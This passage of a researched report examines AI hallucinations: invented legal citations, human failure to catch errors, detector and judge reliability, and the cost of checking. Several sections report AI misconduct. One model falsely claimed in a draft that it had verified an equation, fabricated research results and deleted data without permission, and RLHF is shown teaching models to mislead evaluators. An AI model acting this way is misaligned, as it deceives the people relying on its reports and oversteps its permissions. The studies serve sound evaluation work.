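In a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were also clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. An audit that asks each question once would miss this. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 60 days out of 70, its error rate on that question is 14%, but a single check will record either a success or a failure. Single checks averaged over many questions can still give a fair overall error rate, but they can't show which answers are unstable, and a user who asks only once can't tell either.

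### Invented citations in court and in consultancy

The best-known record of errors in professional work is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list of court and tribunal decisions that found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, usually an invented citation. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

The database of AI hallucinations in legal filings has grown quickly. In May 2025 it had 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. On 4 June 2026 it had 1,545 cases worldwide, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 10 October it had 2,184, 68% of them (1,492) from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that downloaded the data.

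Voss mistakenly gives 1,598 as the number of US cases in June 2026. The US count was still below that four months later, so the number is almost certainly the worldwide total. The worldwide list grew by about five cases a day between June and October, so it would have passed 1,598 in mid-June.

Riana Pfefferkorn, who analyzed the database for Stanford Law School, found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the US cases (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in October 2025). They often cannot afford a lawyer, and may lack the training or the subscriptions to legal databases needed to check a citation. Lawyers make the same mistake. Voss describes an order fining two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

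An invented case is one of the easier errors to discover, because a judge or opposing lawyer who looks it up will not find it. A misleading description of a real case takes longer to check. On HalluHard, search removed most invented references but left many unsupported claims about real sources. If legal tools follow the same pattern, the number of court cases involving invented citations could eventually fall while the less visible errors persist.

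In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee of about AU$440,000 for a government review that contained fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation. A single case doesn't show how common such errors are. To estimate a rate for consultancy reports or scientific papers, auditors would have to check every reference in a random sample, including documents that nobody has complained about.

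Checking references would also miss false statements about the work itself. OpenAI describes an incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to state, falsely, that it had computed and verified an equation. When a user challenged the claim, the script turned out to simply contain the expected result. Even if every reference in the draft had been correct, a reader would have needed to inspect the code to find the problem.

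### Rising counts and falling rates

Charlotin's list grew seventeenfold between May 2025 and October 2026, but nobody knows how many court filings people prepared with AI, so the growth is not evidence that models invent citations more often.

The number of recorded cases can rise while the error rate falls, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people use AI for 20,000 court filings in one year, 1% of the filings contain an invented citation, and courts discover half of those. That year adds 100 cases to the list. Two years later, people use AI for 400,000 filings, 0.4% contain an invented citation, and courts discover three-quarters of those. That year adds 1,200 cases, twelve times as many, although the error rate has fallen by 60%.

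Detection of invented citations is likely to improve as judges learn what to look for and as software, such as Charlotin's automatic reference checker Pelaikan, makes checking easier. The list may also grow as people report older decisions. Each case counts once, whether the filing has one invented citation or fifteen, so the number of cases is a poor guide to the number of errors.

None of this proves that the rate has fallen. Charlotin acknowledges that the list covers only part of the fake citations in court filings. Some go unnoticed, and some courts may ignore them or deal with them without a written decision. The list is good evidence that the problem is widespread and continuing, but it does not show whether newer models are more reliable than older ones.

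Even if newer models are more reliable, professionals may have more to check. If a model doubles the number of plausible hypotheses a scientist has to test, it doubles the work of testing them, whatever its error rate.

### Simple and complex requests

None of these records sorts requests by complexity, so they can't show how much more often a given model errs on long tasks in real use. OpenAI's flagged conversations mix short questions with long ones, and the court list contains only finished filings. A proper comparison would require a random sample of real requests, grouped by the number of claims or dependent steps, with the same graders checking the answers from an older and a newer model.

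OpenAI's simulated deployments come closest to a record of errors in everyday use. For ChatGPT, the company took past conversations, replaced the last response with one from the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a judge model label the results. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI also mentions increases in some categories, apparently including fabricated facts, but says that their overall rate is very low and that the judge is less precise at identifying them.

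In a similar simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, by contrast, the company found that Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. It also observed instances of Sol fabricating research results. This supports the suspicion that a newer model can get better in ordinary conversation and worse in long tasks, but the support is limited because the two simulations counted different things. Most of the coding labels concerned actions, such as deleting data without permission, rather than false statements. OpenAI's staff also tend to use the highest reasoning settings, unlike most users.

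In the simulation for the next model, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also ran a separate test using coding tasks chosen as likely to elicit false reports, such as claims to have run a check that never took place. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

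## Studies of whether people notice the errors

Users can report only the errors they notice, so records of real use are weak evidence about the errors users miss. Experiments can measure missed errors directly because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In most of these experiments, people accept many wrong answers, and at least one kind of training has made wrong answers more convincing. It is less clear whether newer models leave people with more unnoticed errors overall.

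### Plausible answers instead of non-answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 models that OpenAI, Meta and the open BigScience project released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and edited text or data. The researchers estimated how hard people would find each question, tried 15 wordings of it, and classified the responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

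Avoidant responses included refusals and, often in the earliest models, text that did not answer the question. Models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than versions without that training, but also more wrong ones, because they seldom avoided a question, and GPT-4 almost never did. Avoidance rose little as questions became harder, and every model family still failed on some easy ones.

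In a second experiment, participants, most of them non-experts, judged whether the models' responses were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognize as hard. This was rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which take little effort to check.

These results are for old models, and Zhou and colleagues excluded systems that use tools or advanced reasoning. The decline in avoidance has since partly reversed, as the AA-Omniscience results for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon show. The published curves for the human study group missed errors by task and difficulty, not by model, so they don't show that people missed more errors from the newer models. But a plausible wrong answer is harder to notice than an irrelevant string of text, which a user can immediately see doesn't answer the question.

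### Training on human approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They build a reward model that predicts which answers people will approve of, then train the language model to score well on it. If people approve of convincing wrong answers, this training rewards those answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small 7-billion-parameter models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers tried two rewards for the first model, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one based on users' preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the second for programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only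 two or three simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
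| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so carelessness doesn't explain the results.

The trained question-answering model made more consistent arguments than the original model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. It also invented more believable evidence, such as statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, but only 27% of the full set.

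The models are very small by current standards, and the programming reward copied a known weakness in how people check code. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### More convincing errors, or fewer obvious ones

A new model's errors may be mostly subtle because they have become more convincing, or because developers removed the obvious ones first. Suppose an older model makes 70 obvious and 30 subtle errors on a set of tasks, and its successor makes 10 obvious and 25 subtle ones. If a reader catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, the share caught falls from 69% to 40%, but the number missed also falls, from 31 to 21.

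| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 70 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 30 | 25 |
| Subtle share of all errors | 30% | 71% |
| Errors the reader catches | 69 | 14 |
| Errors the reader misses | 31 | 21 |
| Share of errors missed | 31% | 60% |

The newer model makes fewer errors of both kinds, and a third fewer get past the reader, but the reader now misses most of the errors that remain. If 50 of the 70 obvious errors had instead become subtle, the reader would miss 66.

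Wen and colleagues' experiment helps distinguish between the two explanations because it calculated acceptance rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Any obvious errors that training corrected were excluded, so the increase is good evidence that wrong answers became more convincing.

Even so, an answer can lose its obvious errors and still be wrong. The trained programming model made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. If a program has one obvious bug and one subtle bug, fixing only the obvious one improves the program but makes the remaining bug harder to notice.

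Results on HalluHard's research questions fit the second explanation better. Web search removed most of the bad references, so unsupported claims about real sources made up a larger share of the remaining failures. Their share rose from 63% to 88% for GPT-5.2-thinking, although they did not become more common, and from 54% to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, although their number fell by half. Nobody tested whether readers notice the errors in these answers, so the comparison assumes that a misdescribed source is harder to notice than an invented one.

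*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more fluent and plausible. Both explanations predict this result. To find out whether users are worse off, researchers would have to give similar readers an older and a newer model's answers to the same requests, then count the errors they miss in each.

### Trust and the effort of checking

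People may also miss an error because they never look for it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 participants answered short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first of three experiments, people without the assistant got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time.

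The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because some participants would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure. If the assistant affected only the puzzles where people consulted it, accuracy on those fell by roughly 27 points. People with access to the assistant were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

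Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. A 30-second limit lowered accuracy but hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice (72%, versus 75% without a limit). In the third experiment, paying participants for right answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle did not eliminate this tendency. Many participants therefore seem to have accepted answers they had time and reason to check.

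Expertise offers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. No real AI system produced the suggestions, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed a similar bias toward a language model's wrong advice.

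According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify independently. A reader can check an anagram in seconds but may need an afternoon to check a legal memo. That deference is a reason to expect readers to miss more errors in complex work, even if the errors are no more convincing.

### Reasoning, sources and confidence

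Showing people how a model reached its answer could help them judge whether it is right, or simply persuade them that it is. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian university entrance exam. The participants knew the basics but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, presented in one of five ways.

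| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. But in their figures, the trace increased acceptance only of right answers. People accepted wrong answers equally often with and without it. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and the two-sided argument reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. With 25 people in each group, each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so even the seven-point benefit of the two-sided argument could be due to chance.

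Participants were poor judges of which traces helped them. When they rated a trace as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they judged 67% correctly.

Sources may do more than explanations to keep people from relying on wrong answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied reliance on answers to general-knowledge questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

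A confidence score can be accurate without showing users which answers are wrong. If a system is right on 70% of the answers it marks as 70% certain, any one of those answers could still be among the 30% that are wrong. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020, with an older type of AI system, that showing a confidence score brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions.

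A model's low confidence can identify answers that a person should review, but the person then has to judge them independently. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. One form of AI assistance made people much more accurate on the questions the model got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong. When people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

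### When errors are rare

About half the answers were wrong in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Palod and colleagues. Errors are much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI found a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses to prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology.

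Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. A majority vote of seven people slightly increased the share missed, because most people were making the same mistake.

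Feedback can help people miss fewer errors. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Participants also received practice images with the correct answers, and they missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images showed them than when 20% did. A company whose staff review AI-written documents could try something similar by planting known errors. But reading a report is very different from sorting images, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

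When errors become rarer, people can miss a larger share of them but still miss fewer in total. If errors fall from 50 to 10 per hundred answers while the share missed doubles from 40% to 80%, the number missed falls from 20 to 8. Even a reader who stopped checking entirely would miss 10, half as many as before. The harm could still grow if the lower error rate led people to use the model for more important work.

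### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can train models to write answers that people find easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

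The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, and repeated two steps. First, they trained the verifier to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. Then they trained the larger model, the prover, in two roles, rewarding it in one for right solutions that the verifier rated as convincing and in the other for convincing wrong ones. Each round gave the verifier more deceptive examples to learn from.

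By the end of training, people could check the solutions from the helpful role as easily as those the model wrote before training, and the model had become substantially more accurate. It was less accurate than the version trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The wrong solutions from the deceptive role also became subtler, and people seemed to get worse at spotting them, although the evidence for that decline comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

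The correctness reward made solutions harder to check in this study, but it made wrong answers less misleading in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. These results are compatible because rewarding correctness does not reward a model for either persuading people of a wrong answer or writing clearly.

Layout also affects whether people notice errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants GPT-5 solutions, some with one planted error, in six formats. The table gives the results for four of the formats.

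| Format | Preferred overall by | Errors correctly located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Plain steps worked best for finding errors, although slightly more people preferred the format with a plan. A company that chose a format based on user preference could therefore make errors harder to find.

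The 95.5% detection rate, probably 21 of 22 planted errors, shows that people can find errors in a current style of model output under favorable conditions, but it is not an estimate for real work. The participants knew they were looking for mistakes, the solutions averaged about four steps, and each person saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could compare a faulty version with a sound one. Real reasoning traces can run to thousands of words, and in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found DeepSeek-R1's raw traces harder to follow than summaries.

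## Tests of automatic detection and verification

People miss many of the errors in language models' answers, so researchers have built software to detect them. Some of it looks for signs that an answer was a guess, and some compares the answer with outside evidence.

Most detectors give each answer a score, and researchers often summarize a detector's performance with AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

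### Comparing repeated answers

A model that guesses will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their software asks the model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. In the simpler version of the method, the score is

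semantic entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. A split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten different answers give 2.30. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Repeating the question exposes this kind of error.

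The average AUROC was 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version based only on wording. The software splits longer texts into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and asks the model each question several times.

The method sometimes flags correct answers because of trivial differences between responses. For example, one model gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others, and the software treated these as different meanings.

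It also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong and called the error self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
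|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Same classifier, plus a second model's internal states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The 0.46 is almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected errors where the model's answers agreed, and semantic entropy is zero whenever all the answers agree. The declines in the other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare repeated answers. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many or slightly more that repeated. Asking again therefore exposes a smaller share of a larger model's errors, even though the larger model makes fewer in total.

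Detection is also difficult in long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) used four small Qwen3 models to compare the first false claim in a series with the false claims that directly followed it. The later claims were nearly four times as common, and their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower.

The paper's title refers to another result, that errors increase more steeply over the course of an answer in larger models. But larger models start from a much lower error rate. On one test, the largest Qwen3 model's rate rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end, still well below the smallest model's, which rose from 63% to about 72%.

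### Reasoning can hide the warning signs

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested how it affects eight hallucination detectors on answers from four open models. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 settings (57%). The overall effect is modest, since AUROC would fall in about half of the settings if the prompting made no difference.

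A detector that asks the model to check its answer against other samples got worse in 68 of 96 settings. EigenScore, which measures how much repeated answers differ, got worse in 48.

One question was about the actor Walter Matthau's first film. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model referred to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" before giving a wrong answer, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. But three of the 15 answers the researchers sampled named the right film, so repeated sampling still showed some uncertainty.

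Weaker detection doesn't necessarily leave users worse off. On one set of science questions, chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%, while the AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.77. The reasoning steps may have mostly corrected errors the model was already unsure about, leaving the confident ones. Without the steps, a detector would have to catch about three-quarters of the errors to match the error rate the steps achieved alone.

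Traces also contain repeated and irrelevant steps that make errors harder to detect. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) reports that filtering out these steps improved detection by up to 19% on one benchmark.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

Claim-by-claim checking, which HalluHard uses, relies on outside evidence instead of the model's uncertainty. Software splits an answer into claims, searches for passages relevant to each one, and has a model judge whether they support it.

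*HalluScan* (2026) points out that the result depends on how well the software splits the text and finds evidence. The software cannot check a sentence such as "She won it again two years later" until it identifies who won what, and when. If the search misses the right passage, a true claim looks unsupported.

The software doesn't have to search the web when the user supplies the documents. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors with and without reasoning. Each detector reads a question, a document and an answer, then decides whether the document supports the answer. The table gives average results over six datasets for Lynx-8B, an open model trained for this task. The false-alarm rate is the share of supported answers that the detector flags as unsupported.

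| Lynx-8B | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.9% | 83.0% |
| Errors caught with 1% false alarms | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Errors caught with 3% false alarms | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| Errors caught with 5% false alarms | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| Errors caught with 15% false alarms | 71.6% | 77.9% |

Reasoning made the detector more accurate overall, but the detector caught fewer errors when the operator could tolerate very few false alarms. To reduce false alarms, an operator flags only answers that the detector gives a high probability of being wrong. Reasoning pushes these probabilities toward 0 or 1 even when the detector's verdict is wrong, so a stricter threshold no longer filters out the false alarms. In a related test on unsafe messages, a detector gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and a 99% chance at the end.

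The paper's most striking figure also comes from the tests on unsafe messages, where the share caught fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. The loss was smaller for hallucinations, and some datasets showed the opposite effect. On questions about Covid-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 71% of errors with reasoning and 27% without, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Averaging the scores from both modes raised the share caught to 79%, but this requires running the detector twice.

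### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A judge model that has no document or reference answer must rely on what it learned in training. If it learned the same falsehood as the model it is grading, it will mark the error as correct.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025), compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some agreement above 33% is to be expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

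The researchers then used one model as the judge, grading the others against its answers. This overrated models weaker than the judge because errors they shared with it were marked correct. It underrated stronger models because their right answers were marked wrong when the judge had got the question wrong.

Tan and colleagues reported much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. The two results are compatible because Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that Llama got right, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. A different model can therefore catch many errors because it gets different questions right, but its agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems.

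Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. Under the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, the effective number of independent judges is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the result is about 3.5. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, treating every vote as independent produced a significant difference between two systems that disappeared after allowing for the correlation. Judges from different companies had errors about as correlated as judges from the same company.

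Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the language models it tested repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialized grading model, even at high reasoning effort. Looking for contradictions among the judges' verdicts can also miss shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared error leaves no contradiction if it is internally consistent.

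### When most flags are false alarms

As models improve and make fewer false claims, a larger share of a detector's flags will be false alarms, even if the detector works as well as before. If a detector catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, just over half of its flags will be false alarms when 5% of claims are false.

| Per 1,000 claims | 2% are false | 0.2% are false |
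|---|---|---|
| False claims | 20 | 2 |
| False claims flagged | 18 | 1.8 |
| Sound claims flagged | 49 | 49.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 3.5% |

The detector is still useful in both cases. In the first, a person can find 90% of the errors by checking the 67 flagged claims, which make up 7% of the text. But when 27 of every 28 flags are wrong, reviewers may stop taking them seriously, and people already tend to miss rare errors.

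Performance at a low false-alarm rate matters because false alarms can far outnumber the errors caught. At its default setting with reasoning, Lynx-8B caught 83% of errors and wrongly flagged 17% of sound answers. If 20 of 1,000 answers contained errors, it would catch about 17 of them and raise about 170 false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise only about ten false alarms, but it would catch only about nine errors without reasoning, or seven with it.

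Software that checks references has the same problem. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built *HALLMARK*, a benchmark of 2,526 real and faulty bibliography entries. Some faulty entries are entirely invented, and others alter a real paper's title, authors or venue. The table shows how well several checkers identified them. The last column is calculated for a set of references in which 2% are faulty, a rate the researchers consider realistic.

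| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of document identifiers only | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would wrongly flag about eight references in a paper with 50 real ones. Academic conferences have begun to screen submissions this way, and ICLR 2026 rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated citations. A false alarm can therefore amount to an accusation against a named author. The researchers recommend that a person review every flag.

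Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more faulty references, but it still wrongly flagged nearly half of the real ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although no database is complete. Without searches, it wrongly flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it did not recognize them.

A two-stage system did much better. A rule-based program checked each reference against databases and passed only uncertain cases to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as that model, the system caught 99% of faulty references and flagged under 4% of real ones. These figures are probably too favorable, since the researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark. Even at these rates, about two-thirds of the system's flags would be false alarms if 2% of references were faulty.

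The ranking also depends on whether citing a real paper with the wrong venue counts as a hallucination, and conferences have not agreed on this.

### Checks for multi-step work

A person repairing a long piece of work needs to know what is wrong, and a general-purpose detector gives only a score. Checks designed for particular kinds of work can be more reliable and more informative, though each leaves something unchecked.

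**Recalculation.** Solving the earlier remainder problem again without the model's steps shows that the answer is wrong, but not where the first mistake occurred. Repeating a calculation also can't reveal that the formula was unsuitable. Recalculating with the five-dimensional formulas that two models misapplied in TheoPhysEval would only reproduce the wrong number. A different method, or a special case with a known answer, is a better test. When two results disagree, either could be wrong, as the errors in TheoPhysEval's human solutions show.

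**Running code and tests.** Running a program immediately exposes a call to a function that does not exist. Tests also compare the program's output with the expected result, but only for the inputs someone chose to try. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year gives the right answer for 2023 and 2024 and the wrong one for 1900. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, an evaluator accepted one of the faulty programs because the inputs they tried did not expose the error.

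If the same model writes the program and its tests, it may misread the requirements the same way both times. Someone also has to inspect the code, since a script may contain the expected result instead of computing it, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

**Step-level verifiers** are models that judge each step of a solution separately. In the remainder problem, a good one would flag the first wrong remainder, which shows the person or model repairing the solution where to start. It may still miss a case that the solution never considers, because there is no step to flag. It also needs the steps themselves. Yu and colleagues note that a summary of a reasoning trace can't establish what happened in the steps it leaves out.

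The chance of a false alarm, like the chance of an error, grows with the number of steps in a solution. If a verifier wrongly flags 1% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one step in a correct 200-step solution. Rejecting every solution with a flagged step would therefore discard most correct solutions of that length.

Reference checkers such as those in HALLMARK test only whether the bibliographic details are right. On HalluHard's research questions, even a perfect checker of this kind would have found only 12% of the failures by GPT-5.2-thinking with web search, and 23% of those by Claude Opus 4.5. Finding the rest requires opening the source and reading the relevant passage. Even then, the source may be wrong or out of date, and the answer may leave out another passage that changes the conclusion.

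**Formal proof.** A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. It is the strongest of these checks because it tests every step and does not depend on another model's judgment. But the formal statement it is given may not match the intended problem. If the statement mistakenly assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion about that number, because the assumptions contradict each other.

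The definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, a popular proof checker, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. So someone who understands the problem still has to read the statement and its definitions. For most work outside mathematics and software, such as a memo on a contract, no complete formal statement exists.

### Where to spend the effort

Checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than doing the work by hand or gives a better result. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) sets out a formal model of this choice. In simplified form, the expected cost of giving a task to an AI system and checking the result is

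*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *w*

where *a* is the cost of using the system, *v* the cost of checking, *p* the chance that the system is right, *c* the share of its errors that the check catches, and *w* the cost of doing the task by hand. The last term is the cost of redoing the work when the check finds an error.

Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand. The system takes half an hour and is right 80% of the time. Checking its result takes three hours and catches 90% of errors, and a person redoes the task by hand when an error is caught. The expected total is 0.5 + 3 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.3 hours. If checking takes eight hours, the total is 10.3 hours, and using the system no longer saves time. In both cases, 2% of the results contain an error that the check missed, which matters if a person would have made fewer.

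The time needed to check a model's work varies widely between tasks. A suite of tests may check a program in seconds, and a reader can look up a quotation in a minute or two. But a lawyer may have to read all the contracts to find what a legal memo has left out, and that is most of the original work. Omissions were the main reason the best system failed on Harvey's legal benchmark. A model could therefore write such memos with almost no false statements and still save less time than its accuracy suggests.

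Asking an AI tool for evidence can reduce how much of its output people need to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimates the share that reviewers in a regulated firm must check to keep errors within a set limit. They had to check everything when the tool did not indicate its confidence. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut this to 49%, and the errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 test configurations. Having the tool also verify its own work reduced the share to 44%, but this version took 2.3 times as long and was the only one to exceed the limit.

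*Sherlock* (2025), a study of agent workflows, found that some expensive verifiers added little accuracy and that redundant checks sometimes reduced it by introducing conflicting judgments. Spending the same money on a different kind of evidence, such as a document or a test run, will often achieve more than another check by a similar model.

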